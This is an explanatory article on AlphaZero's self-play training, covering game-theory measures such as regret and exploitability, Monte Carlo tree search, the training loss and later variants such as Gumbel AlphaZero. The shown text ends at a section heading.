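# AlphaZero's self-play as a multiagent training procedure: its outputs and how they compare with those of other learners

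## Two-player games, policies and training procedures

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without studying human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings, then played against itself, using the same network to choose moves for both sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported superhuman play in all three games within 24 hours of training. The training method can be viewed as a procedure that takes a game and some settings and produces a way of playing each side. Many other methods do the same, and game theory provides the vocabulary for comparing their results.

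AlphaZero had two forerunners, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which learned first from 30 million positions in human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, the following March. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the earlier, champion-defeating AlphaGo 100–0. AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, appeared as a preprint in December 2017 and in the journal *Science* a year later. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

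### Games with two players and nothing hidden

In chess and Go, two players take turns, chance plays no part, and both players can see the whole board. Game theorists call this last property *perfect information*. Both games are also *zero-sum*, meaning the two players' results always add up to zero. In AlphaZero, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Poker lacks perfect information because each player holds cards the other cannot see. A negotiation over a pool of goods is usually not zero-sum, because both sides gain from reaching some deal and get nothing if the talks fail.

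A formal description of a game like chess has four parts: the possible positions, the legal moves in each, a rule that gives the next position after a move, and the result at the end. The position has to contain everything the rules depend on. In chess, this includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain and how often the position has already occurred.

The solution to a two-player game can't be a fixed sequence of moves, as it is for a one-player puzzle, because nobody knows the opponent's moves in advance. A player needs an answer to everything the opponent might do, as Hoffmann explains in the university lecture slides *Game Tree Search, Learning Architectures*. A *policy* provides this by giving the probability of each legal move in every position. It is *deterministic* if it always puts the whole probability on one move. A *policy profile* consists of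 one policy for each player, such as one for Black and one for White. The profile determines the expected result of the game from any position, which is called the position's *value* under that profile.

### Best response, regret and exploitability

Let b be a policy for Black, w a policy for White, and u(b, w) Black's expected result when b plays against w. White's expected result is −u(b, w).

A *best response* to w is a policy that gives Black the highest possible result while w stays fixed. *Regret* is the amount by which a player fell short of a best response:

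Black's regret = [max over b′ of u(b′, w)] − u(b, w)

White's regret is defined the same way, with the roles exchanged. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player has positive regret, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own policy.

Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient test case because it is simple enough to work out by hand, although it is a game of imperfect information, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row.

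| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the policy "always rock" draws every round against itself and so scores 0, but an opponent who plays paper gains 1 every round against it. When both players always choose rock, each therefore has a regret of 1. The equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3, because every reply to that mixture scores 0 on average. Two equilibrium players also average 0 against each other, so a policy's score against a copy of itself does not measure its quality. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example to explain why predictable play is dangerous in games such as poker.

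*Exploitability* belongs to a single policy. It is how much an ideal opponent could gain against that policy, compared with what the opponent would get in equilibrium. If v is Black's result in equilibrium, then

exploitability of b = v − [min over w′ of u(b, w′)]

"Always rock" has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0.

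Regret and exploitability are easy to confuse. Suppose one player always chooses rock and the other always chooses scissors. The rock player wins every round and has no regret, but its policy still has an exploitability of 1, even though this opponent doesn't exploit it. The scissors player scores −1 and could have scored +1 with paper, so its regret is 2, while the exploitability of "always scissors" is 1. The totals over both players are equal (0 + 2 = 1 + 1). This is true in every two-player zero-sum game, because the players' scores cancel in one sum and the equilibrium values cancel in the other. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that one can therefore compute the exploitability of a whole profile without knowing the value of the game. The paper calls the sum over the players NashConv and uses "exploitability" for the average per player,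 so the same profile in a two-player game can have two published figures that differ by a factor of two.

### Why equilibria are interchangeable

A game can have many equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game this causes no trouble, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that (b, w) and (b′, w′) are both equilibria. In an equilibrium Black cannot raise u by switching policy, and White cannot lower it. Applying this four times gives

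u(b, w) ≤ u(b, w′) ≤ u(b′, w′) ≤ u(b′, w) ≤ u(b, w)

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Both equilibria therefore have the same value v, and so do the crossed pairs (b, w′) and (b′, w). The crossed pairs are equilibria too. No policy for Black scores more than v against w′, since w′ comes from an equilibrium, and for the same reason no policy for White holds b's score below v.

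This is why a policy for Black can be called optimal without naming the White policy that goes with it. The argument fails outside zero-sum games. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other football. Meeting at the opera is an equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 and 1, and so is meeting at the football, with payoffs of 1 and 2. If one person follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they go to different places and both get 0.

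### Working back from the end

A finite zero-sum game of perfect information has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, and in principle there is a simple method for finding it. The rules give the result of every final position. One move before the end, the player to move can compare the final positions within reach and pick the best, which gives those earlier positions a value as well. The same step then works one move further back, and so on until the opening position. In symbols, let V(s) be the value of position s for the player to move, under perfect play by both sides, and let f(s, a) be the position after move a:

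V(s) = the result of the game, if s is a final position

V(s) = max over legal moves a of −V(f(s, a)), otherwise

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. This method is *minimax*.

For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Let V(n) be +1 if the player to move with n stones left can force a win, and −1 otherwise. If no stones remain, the player to move has already lost, so V(0) = −1. With one or two stones left, the mover takes them all, so V(1) = V(2) = +1. With three stones, either move leaves the opponent with one or two, so V(3) = −1. The pattern repeats, and the optimal policy is to leave a multiple of three whenever possible.

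A player cannot do better by randomising, because at each position a random choice among the finitely many moves yields an average of their values, which is never larger than the largest value. This argument requires perfect information, because the player must know which position the game has reached. In matching pennies, both players choose a side of a coin at the same time, and one wants the sides to match while the other wants them to differ. Garrido-Merchán checks all four combinations and shows that one player wants to switch in each, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium.

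The method is impractical for chess and Go because there are too many possible games. According to the AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues, a typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, and a game lasts about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. That makes roughly 10^124 possible sequences of moves for chess and 10^360 for Go. Experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, but no calculation has shown this. Exact exploitability is also impractical to compute, since finding a best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. AlphaZero replaces the full calculation with a network's estimates and a selective search.

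### Training procedures as functions

AlphaZero is one instance of a general definition that Li and Wellman (2024) give in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their formal name for the thing they define is "multiagent training algorithm"; "training procedure" is a plainer name for it. It is a procedure, with some randomness inside, that produces a policy profile π:

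π = M(G, Θ, ω)

- M is the training procedure itself.
- G is the game, normally in the form of a simulator. The procedure submits moves to the simulator and gets back observations and results, so nobody has to write out the full game tree.
- Θ (theta) stands for the hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter fixes and that training does not change.
- ω (omega) is the seed, the number that fixes all random choices in a training run.

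Li and Wellman use AlphaZero as an example. G can be a Go simulator. Θ includes the neural network's architecture and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each adjustment to the network is and when the adjustments become smaller. The output is a profile of two policies, one for White and one for Black. Someone who only wants to play White can use just the White policy.

Li and Wellman's notation lets us distinguish several things that the name "AlphaZero" can refer to. For their AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of three games, using the same architecture and hyperparameters except for the exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. In Li and Wellman's terms, M stayed fixed, Θ stayed almost fixed, and G took three values, which produced three different profiles. Other researchers have run the procedure again.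 Timbers and colleagues, for example, trained the "AlphaZero" they set out to exploit from scratch instead of using DeepMind's original. A claim that AlphaZero can or cannot do something may therefore concern M or one particular π.

According to Li and Wellman, the same procedure, run on the same game with the same hyperparameters, can produce policies that behave very differently when only the random seed changes. In a negotiation game, for example, separate runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. A single trained profile is thus one draw from a range of possible outcomes. Li and Wellman also leave the experimenter some freedom to decide what counts as a different procedure. AlphaZero with a large network and AlphaZero with a small one can be treated as two settings of one M or as two entries in a comparison.

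### Solving a game and beating other players

Li and Wellman distinguish how well a training procedure solves the game from how well its policies do against policies from other procedures. Someone who regards training procedures as "game-solvers" will measure how accurately and quickly they approach a Nash equilibrium, but someone who wants policies to play with has to consider who else will be playing.

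In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability gets at least the value of the game against every opponent, and Li and Wellman accept that distance from equilibrium may be a sufficient measure for such games. But exploitability and performance against a particular opponent can rank the same policies differently. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability solves the game, yet it only draws on average against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper is as exploitable as a policy can be, but it beats that opponent every round.

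Timbers and colleagues found a gap of this kind between trained players. In Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, they trained a policy with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and matched it against a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. The A2C policy lost by 0.72 per game. A true best response would have beaten it by about 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, compared with 2.37 for a player who picks moves at random. After 100,000 games of training, the policy was therefore slightly more exploitable than random play, which the match score did not show.

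Exploitability can also be misleading. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable, even though they are not equally good. Where the games are small enough, some researchers report both exploitability and head-to-head results. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), for instance, does so for seven algorithms on five games. In chess and Go, exact exploitability is infeasible to compute, and researchers have relied mainly on matches. Li and Wellman propose treating the choice of a training procedure as a move in a larger game, with the scores of the resulting policies as its payoffs. They designed this approach with non-zero-sum games in mind.

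## How the self-play loop works

In AlphaZero's self-play, a tree search guided by the network chooses the moves for both sides. Training then brings the network's output closer to the search's choices and the results of the games, and the cycle repeats with the updated network guiding the search. At the start of training, the only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine the legal moves and the result of a finished game.

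### One training cycle

The network is a function (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is a position and θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The output p gives a probability for each move. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the others so that they add to 1. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the value of the position for the player to move. In AlphaGo Zero, v estimated the chance of winning. Chess and shogi allow draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The program presents every board from the point of view of the player to move, which lets one network play both sides.

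A self-play game and the training on it go as follows:

1. The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from the current position. The search consists of a fixed number of simulations, each of which follows one line of play to a position that is new to the tree or to the end of the game.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move in the current position and turns these visit counts into probabilities π.
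3. It draws a move from π and plays it. The same steps then choose the opponent's move.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program stores every position of the game with its π and with z, seen from the side of the player to move.
5. Training draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts θ so that p moves towards π and v towards z.

Here π means the search probabilities in a single position, whereas in Li and Wellman's notation it stood for a whole policy profile. The general formula for turning the visit count N(a) of move a into a probability is

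π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

where τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the counts, so counts of 10, 5 and 2 give 59%, 29% and 12%. With τ = 0.5 they become 78%, 19% and 3%, and as τ approaches 0 the most visited move takes all the probability. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, to get a variety of positions, and then always played the most visited move. The AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues describes moves in proportion to the counts during training and the most visited move in matches against other programs.

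### One simulation

For each move from each position in the tree, the search stores four numbers: the visit count n, the sum W of all evaluations passed back through the move, their average Q = W/n, and the prior P, the probability the network gave the move. Each simulation has three phases.

In the *selection* phase, it starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score

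Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other part is a bonus for moves that the network considers promising and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows. For a neglected move it increases slowly with N, so any move with a positive prior gets its turn if the search runs long enough. This rule is a variant of one known as PUCT.

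Selection ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. In the *expansion and evaluation* phase, the program adds this position and runs the network on it once. The probabilities p become the priors of its moves, and v becomes the position's evaluation. The moves' counts and Q values start at zero. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead of v. The original AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from each new position and mixed the result into the evaluation, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do not.

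The *backup* phase carries the evaluation back along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. The evaluation's sign changes at every step, as in minimax. Frankston and Howard (2026) write out these sign changes in pseudocode in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*.

After playing a move, the program keeps the part of the tree below that move, with all its statistics, and discards the rest.

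In an example of the selection rule with three moves and c = 1, the search has made 16 visits so far, so √N = 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 ≈ 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

The next simulation takes C. Suppose it continues with a reply by the opponent, reaches a position in which the first player is to move again, and gets v = 0.20 from the network. The average for C falls from 0.40 to (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30, and its count rises to 2. C now has 2 of 17 visits, or 12%, which is above its prior of 10%. If the search stopped here, training would push the network to give C a slightly higher probability. If the search continues, the following simulation takes C again, because its new score of about 0.44 is still the highest of the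 three.

Conventional chess programs such as Stockfish compute the minimax value of the positions they have searched, while AlphaZero averages the evaluations below each move. Silver and colleagues suggest in the preprint that averaging suits neural networks because the errors of many evaluations tend to cancel. Minimax picks out extreme values, so it can carry the largest error up to the top of the tree. But averaging also counts weak replies, which pull Q away from the minimax value until the search has concentrated its visits on the strong ones.

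### Noise at the root

A search of limited length may never visit a move with a very low prior. In the example, a fourth move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits would have a bonus of 0.004, too small for the search to realistically choose it over the other three. Since the network learns from visit counts, training would then never correct the move's prior if it was too low.

During self-play, the program therefore mixes random noise into the priors of the current position, the *root* of the tree. Silver and colleagues give the formula in the AlphaGo Zero paper:

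P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The numbers η(a) are positive, add up to 1, and come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities. The program sets the distribution so that most of the noise falls on a few moves. If the fourth move received η = 0.8, its prior would rise to about 0.2 and its score to 0.80, which would put it ahead of A, B and C. If it then did badly in the first few simulations, its Q would drop and the search would return to the other moves. A bad move can still collect a few visits this way, and these become part of the training target.

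### What the network learns from a game

Training reduces the following quantity, the *loss*, summed over a batch of stored positions:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the player to move went on to win and the network had predicted v = 0.2, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Similar positions can lead to different results, and the average result is the prediction with the smallest squared error. If White wins three out of four such games and loses one, the best prediction for White is 0.5. The network thus learns the expected result when the search player plays itself. Because that play includes mistakes and experimental moves, the expected result can differ from the value under perfect play.

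The second term is −Σ_a π(a) log p(a), the *cross-entropy* between the search probabilities π and the network's probabilities p. It is smallest when p equals π. In the example above, the search probabilities after 17 visits are 10/17, 5/17 and 2/17, and the network's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the cross-entropy is 0.9255. If p matched π exactly, it would still be 0.9238 rather than zero, because π is spread over several moves. The network computes p from a raw score for each move, and the derivative of this term with respect to a move's raw score is p(a) − π(a). For C this is 0.100 − 0.118 = −0.018, so a training step raises C's score a little.

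The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c (unrelated to the c in the selection rule). It discourages large weights, which helps prevent *overfitting*, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

The loss contains no direct reward for making a winning move. If the network gave a move a low probability and the move won the game, the result changes v for the positions in that game. The result affects p only later, when the new values lead the search to visit such moves more often.

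### From the 55% test to continuous updating

In AlphaGo Zero, the best player so far generated the self-play games. After every 1,000 training steps, the system saved a checkpoint and matched it against that player over 400 games. The checkpoint became the new best player only if it won more than 55% of them. Otherwise the old player kept generating games while training continued in parallel.

Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% so that a checkpoint would be unlikely to pass by luck. Go games had no draws, so the number of wins in 400 games between equal players has a standard deviation of 10. Passing required more than 220 wins, about two standard deviations above the expected 200, so an equal player would pass about one time in fifty. The test compared the checkpoint with only one opponent, so passing did not imply that it would do better against every other player.

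AlphaZero dropped the test and instead keeps one network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest parameters. This removes the need for evaluation games and lets new knowledge enter the data immediately, but a harmful update also affects the data at once and has to be corrected through further play. AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways too, such as not using the symmetries of the Go board, so matches between the two programs cannot isolate the effect of dropping the test.

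### Search as policy improvement

Policy iteration is a classic method for finding optimal policies. It alternates between evaluation, which estimates the value of each position under the current policy, and improvement, which uses these values to choose better moves. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe their algorithm as approximate policy iteration. The results of self-play games provide the evaluation, and the search provides the improvement. The search starts from the network's move probabilities and usually produces better ones, which the network then learns to reproduce.

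Experiments with MuZero support this emphasis on learning. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of being given the rules. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) separates the uses of search in MuZero and finds that search helps most during training, where it computes the learning targets and generates the data. Using search to choose moves at playing time mattered less across the environments in the study.

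Why should visit counts make a good target? Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found that the counts approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Let P be the network's policy in a position with k moves, and let y be any other set of probabilities for these moves. The best compromise between high values and closeness to P is the y that maximises

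Σ_a Q(a) y(a) − λ Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), with λ = c√N / (k + N)

The first sum is the average Q value under y. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far y is from P. It grows without limit if y gives almost no probability to a move that P considers possible, so the solution never abandons a move completely. The weight λ shrinks roughly like 1/√N, which means that the network's opinion counts for less and the search values count for more as the search gets longer. The solution is

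y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The selection rule's score for a move can be rewritten as Q + λP/ŷ, where ŷ is the move's share of the visits. Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move in this calculation to avoid division by zero. Frankston and Howard point out that all moves have the same score, α, at the solution. The search always visits the move with the highest score, which raises that move's share and brings its score down towards the others. Each simulation therefore pushes the visit shares towards the solution, as long as the Q values don't change.

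For the table of moves A, B and C, λ is 4/19 ≈ 0.21 and α is about 0.45. The solution gives A 36%, B 21% and C 43%. The visit shares are still 58%, 32% and 11%, because the search has tried C only once, too few times for its share to reflect its high value. If the Q values stayed the same for 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, the solution would give C about 89%.

The delay matters in short searches. If the Q values in the table are correct, the network's policy has an average value of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.145. After 16 visits, a policy that chooses moves in proportion to their visits has an average value of 0.134, so training on these counts would make the network worse. One more visit to C raises the average to 0.150.

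Grill and colleagues tested a version of MuZero that used the exact solution instead of the counts when searching, choosing moves and training. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, it clearly beat the original with 5 simulations per move but was only slightly better with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target, which fits the idea that counts are too coarse a record of a short search. The experiments covered video games and simulated robot control, but Grill and colleagues expect similar gains for AlphaZero because it uses the same search procedure as MuZero.

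Later work has kept this interpretation. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses it to justify a parallel search. Frankston and Howard compute the solution at every position in the tree, working from the leaves up, and distribute the simulations in advance according to the priors. The tree adapts less to the search results, but the computer can evaluate many positions at once. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello, they trained networks of the same quality in about a third of the time.

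### Guaranteed improvement with few simulations

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) starts from a small example in which a plausible search makes the policy worse. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. If there is time to examine only two moves, a search that examines the two most probable and plays the better one earns 0, because it never examines the third.

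AlphaZero's root noise would sometimes bring the third move into view, but it gives no guarantee. As Danihelka and colleagues observe, if the network's policy is already optimal, adding noise can make it worse. Their alternative, Gumbel AlphaZero, replaces this noise with a different kind of randomness. For each move, it draws a random number g(a) from the *Gumbel distribution* and adds it to the network's raw score for the move, here written r(a). The Gumbel distribution has a convenient property: the move with the highest g + r is an exact random draw from the network's policy. The moves with the m highest totals are a draw of m different moves. The search examines these m moves, finds their values q(a), and plays the one with the highest

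g(a) + r(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function.

To prove that this does at least as well as the network, fix g and let b be the move with the highest g + r, and a the move that the algorithm plays. Both are among the m moves. Since b has the higher g + r but a has the higher total, σ(q(a)) must be at least as large as σ(q(b)), so q(a) ≥ q(b). This is true for every draw of g, so it is also true on average. The average of q(b) is the average result of the network's policy, because b is a draw from that policy. In the three-move example, the third move is among two randomly drawn moves about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the average result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

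The proof assumes that the search finds the correct value of every move it examines. In practice these values are estimates that improve with more simulations. Gumbel AlphaZero uses *Sequential Halving* to give more simulations to the most promising moves. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, for example, it divides the simulations into four phases of about 50. In each phase all remaining moves get the same number of visits, and after each phase the worse half is dropped. This method suits the root because only the final choice matters there, whereas AlphaZero's selection rule is also designed to keep the average value of the moves visited during the search high.

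Danihelka and colleagues also replace the visit counts as the training target. They give every unexamined move the average value of the current policy, then shift probability from moves with lower values to moves with higher ones. In the three-move example, a search that examined only the first two moves would find that both are worth 0, below the average of 0.2, so the new target would shift probability to the unexamined third move. This too is guaranteed to improve the policy if the values are correct.

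In experiments on a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. All players had 800 simulations per move in the evaluation games, so the difference came from training. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals on the full Go board and in chess. The Gumbel guarantee is thus most useful when the search runs few simulations relative to the number of possible moves, since AlphaZero's heuristics already work well in longer searches.

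### Why exact improvement leads to minimax play

Suppose a program could store a separate policy and value for every position, calculate the values exactly, and in each round change the policy at every position to pick a move with the highest value. In a finite game of perfect information, this procedure reaches minimax play.

The reason is that correct values spread backwards from the end of the game, as in the minimax calculation, by at least one move per round. After k rounds, play is therefore perfect in every position from which the game can last at most k more moves. Perfect play in every position takes at most as many rounds as there are moves in the longest possible game.

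The game in which players take one or two stones per turn illustrates the process. The starting policy always takes one stone, and the program keeps its current move when two moves look equally good. Each entry is the result for the player to move if both sides follow the current policy.

| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
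| After round 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| After round 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After round 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The last row agrees with the minimax values. With five stones, the value starts out correct, becomes wrong in round 2 and is then correct again. In round 2, the player with five stones still leaves four, because the old policy lost with four stones. But the opponent has improved in the same round and now wins with four. Each side improves against the other side's previous policy, so its new policy may not be better against the new opponent.

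With a single decision-maker, exact policy iteration never lowers the value of any position, and standard convergence proofs use this fact. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) cannot use it for two players. It instead proves that if each round looks enough moves ahead, the gap between the current values and the equilibrium values shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. The paper mentions AlphaZero's tree search as a practical way to look ahead.

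*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information but can cycle in other games. But *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a game of perfect information in which players who repeatedly learn a best response to each other's last policy never settle. A best response only has to choose well in the positions that arise against that particular opponent. It can play badly elsewhere, and those bad choices may mislead the opponent in the next round. Convergence is certain if each best response is *subgame perfect*, meaning that it chooses well in every position, including those the current game would not reach.

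Silver and Barreto (2022) state a similar condition in *Simulation-based Search* for updating one position at a time. The method approaches an optimal policy if it updates every move in every position infinitely often. They formulate this for a single decision-maker. They also describe AlphaZero's own improvement step as heuristic and suggest that a provably sound one could replace it.

### Where the argument breaks down in practice

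AlphaZero's network represents all positions with the same weights, because chess and Go have too many positions to keep a separate entry for each. A training step that corrects the output for one position also changes the output for others, sometimes for the worse. Even if the search finds an improved policy for every stored position, the network may be unable to reproduce them all. The training loss rewards closeness to the search probabilities, but when two moves have similar probabilities, a small error in p can still change which one ranks higher. The guarantees of Danihelka and colleagues apply to the policy that the search produces, before the network is trained to match it.

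The search also depends on the network's value estimates. In the earlier example, C looked good because a single evaluation gave it 0.40. If its true value were −0.40, the network's original policy would be worth 0.065 and the policy after 17 visits 0.056, so the search would have made the policy worse. More simulations can expose such an error by looking further ahead, unless the network also misjudges the later positions.

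Even with correct values, a finite search does not put all its visits on the best move. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. AlphaZero's selection rule keeps sampling the worse machine, whose share of the visits falls only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. Halving that share therefore takes about four times as many simulations.

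Self-play covers a limited set of positions because games begin at the starting position and follow moves that the current player tends to choose. In the game with stones, suppose that training always starts with five stones. A good player takes two and leaves three, so a pile of four hardly ever occurs. The network's output for four stones may then be wrong without hurting its results in self-play, but an opponent who takes only one stone would leave a pile of four. Root noise and random move choice broaden the range of positions, but they cannot cover all of chess or Go.

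Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control In Alphazero For Effective Policy Improvement*, link this gap to search quality. The search needs accurate values for the positions in its tree, many of which don't occur in self-play games. Their method, Go-Exploit, therefore starts some training games from an archive of interesting positions later in the game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) likewise warns that an agent can get excellent results from the standard starting position and still choose wrong moves in other positions. It reports such errors in games small enough to check against perfect play.

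## What a training run produces

When AlphaZero's training ends, several different things remain in storage, and the name "AlphaZero" can refer to more than one of them:

- The final weights are the numbers θ that define the network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested an AlphaZero chess network with 27.6 million parameters.
- The raw network chooses a move without search, usually the one to which it gives the highest probability.
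- The search player combines the network with tree search. The same weights give a different search player for every simulation budget, meaning the number of simulations per move.
- The checkpoints are copies of the network from different moments of training. AlphaGo Zero's longest run produced about 3,100 of them.
- The record of self-play games contains the positions, search probabilities and results. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go.

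In Li and Wellman's definition, a training procedure returns a policy profile. AlphaZero's training produces network weights, which become a policy only once someone decides how the program will use them to choose moves, and with what search budget. Someone also has to pick a checkpoint, and the last one is not always the best. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Tian, Ma and colleagues trained an open Go reimplementation of AlphaZero for 1.5 million steps. Its strength varied widely from one checkpoint to another, even after they lowered the learning rate. They compared checkpoints in pairs and chose one from step 1.29 million as their "final" model, so its results reflect this selection as well as AlphaZero's training.

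Researchers have also used the other checkpoints and the game record. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses a series of checkpoints to study the order in which the network learns. The network learned the value of the pieces mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and standard opening moves between steps 25,000 and 60,000. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained four new networks on the last 2 million self-play games of an earlier run to compare architectures on identical data.

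### One network, two policies

AlphaZero trains one network but returns a policy for each side, because the input always shows the board from the mover's point of view. In Go, the input consists of 17 grids the size of the board. Eight show the mover's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones, and one gives the mover's colour. The network needs the colour because White receives extra points for moving second, which the stones do not show. With p_θ for the network's move probabilities, the raw profile is

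b(s) = p_θ(s, Black)

w(s) = p_θ(s, White)

Two separate learners would have two sets of weights, one for each colour. Li and Wellman's comparison includes two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the results of play. Each player has its own networks in IDPPO, while the players share networks in MAPPO.

Because both sides share one network, it can use a tactic as White that it learned as Black. Each game also provides training positions from both sides, whereas a separate learner would train only on its own side's decisions. But the two sides then tend to have the same gaps. If the network does not recognise a certain attack, Black won't try it and White won't guard against it, so the attack may never appear in the training games. With separate learners, Black might discover the attack first, and White would then lose games until it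 found a defence, although neither discovery is guaranteed.

AlphaZero's search uses the shared network to predict the opponent's replies. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent uses the same network, but the predictions may be quite wrong against a different program. A designer with two separate learners would have to decide which network should predict the replies.

### Training games and match games

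In matches, AlphaZero always takes the most visited move, without the root noise and random move choice it uses in self-play. That randomness also affects the network's move probabilities. If all 20 possible first moves in chess were equally likely, their *entropy*, a measure of spread, would be 4.32 bits. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits for three runs after a million training steps, about the spread of seven or eight equally likely moves. According to the paper, every first move keeps some probability because the network learns from games with noise and random move choice.

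The search budget differs even more. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move to generate its training data. In the match against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions per second. That is up to 4.8 million positions per move, about 6,000 times the training budget.

Two players that always choose the most visited move may repeat the same game over and over. When AlphaZero faced a version of Stockfish with a fixed book of opening moves, Silver and colleagues made AlphaZero's opening moves slightly random. This avoided duplicate games but led to more losses. Ruoss and colleagues instead started their games from a catalogue of known openings.

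### How much search adds at playing time

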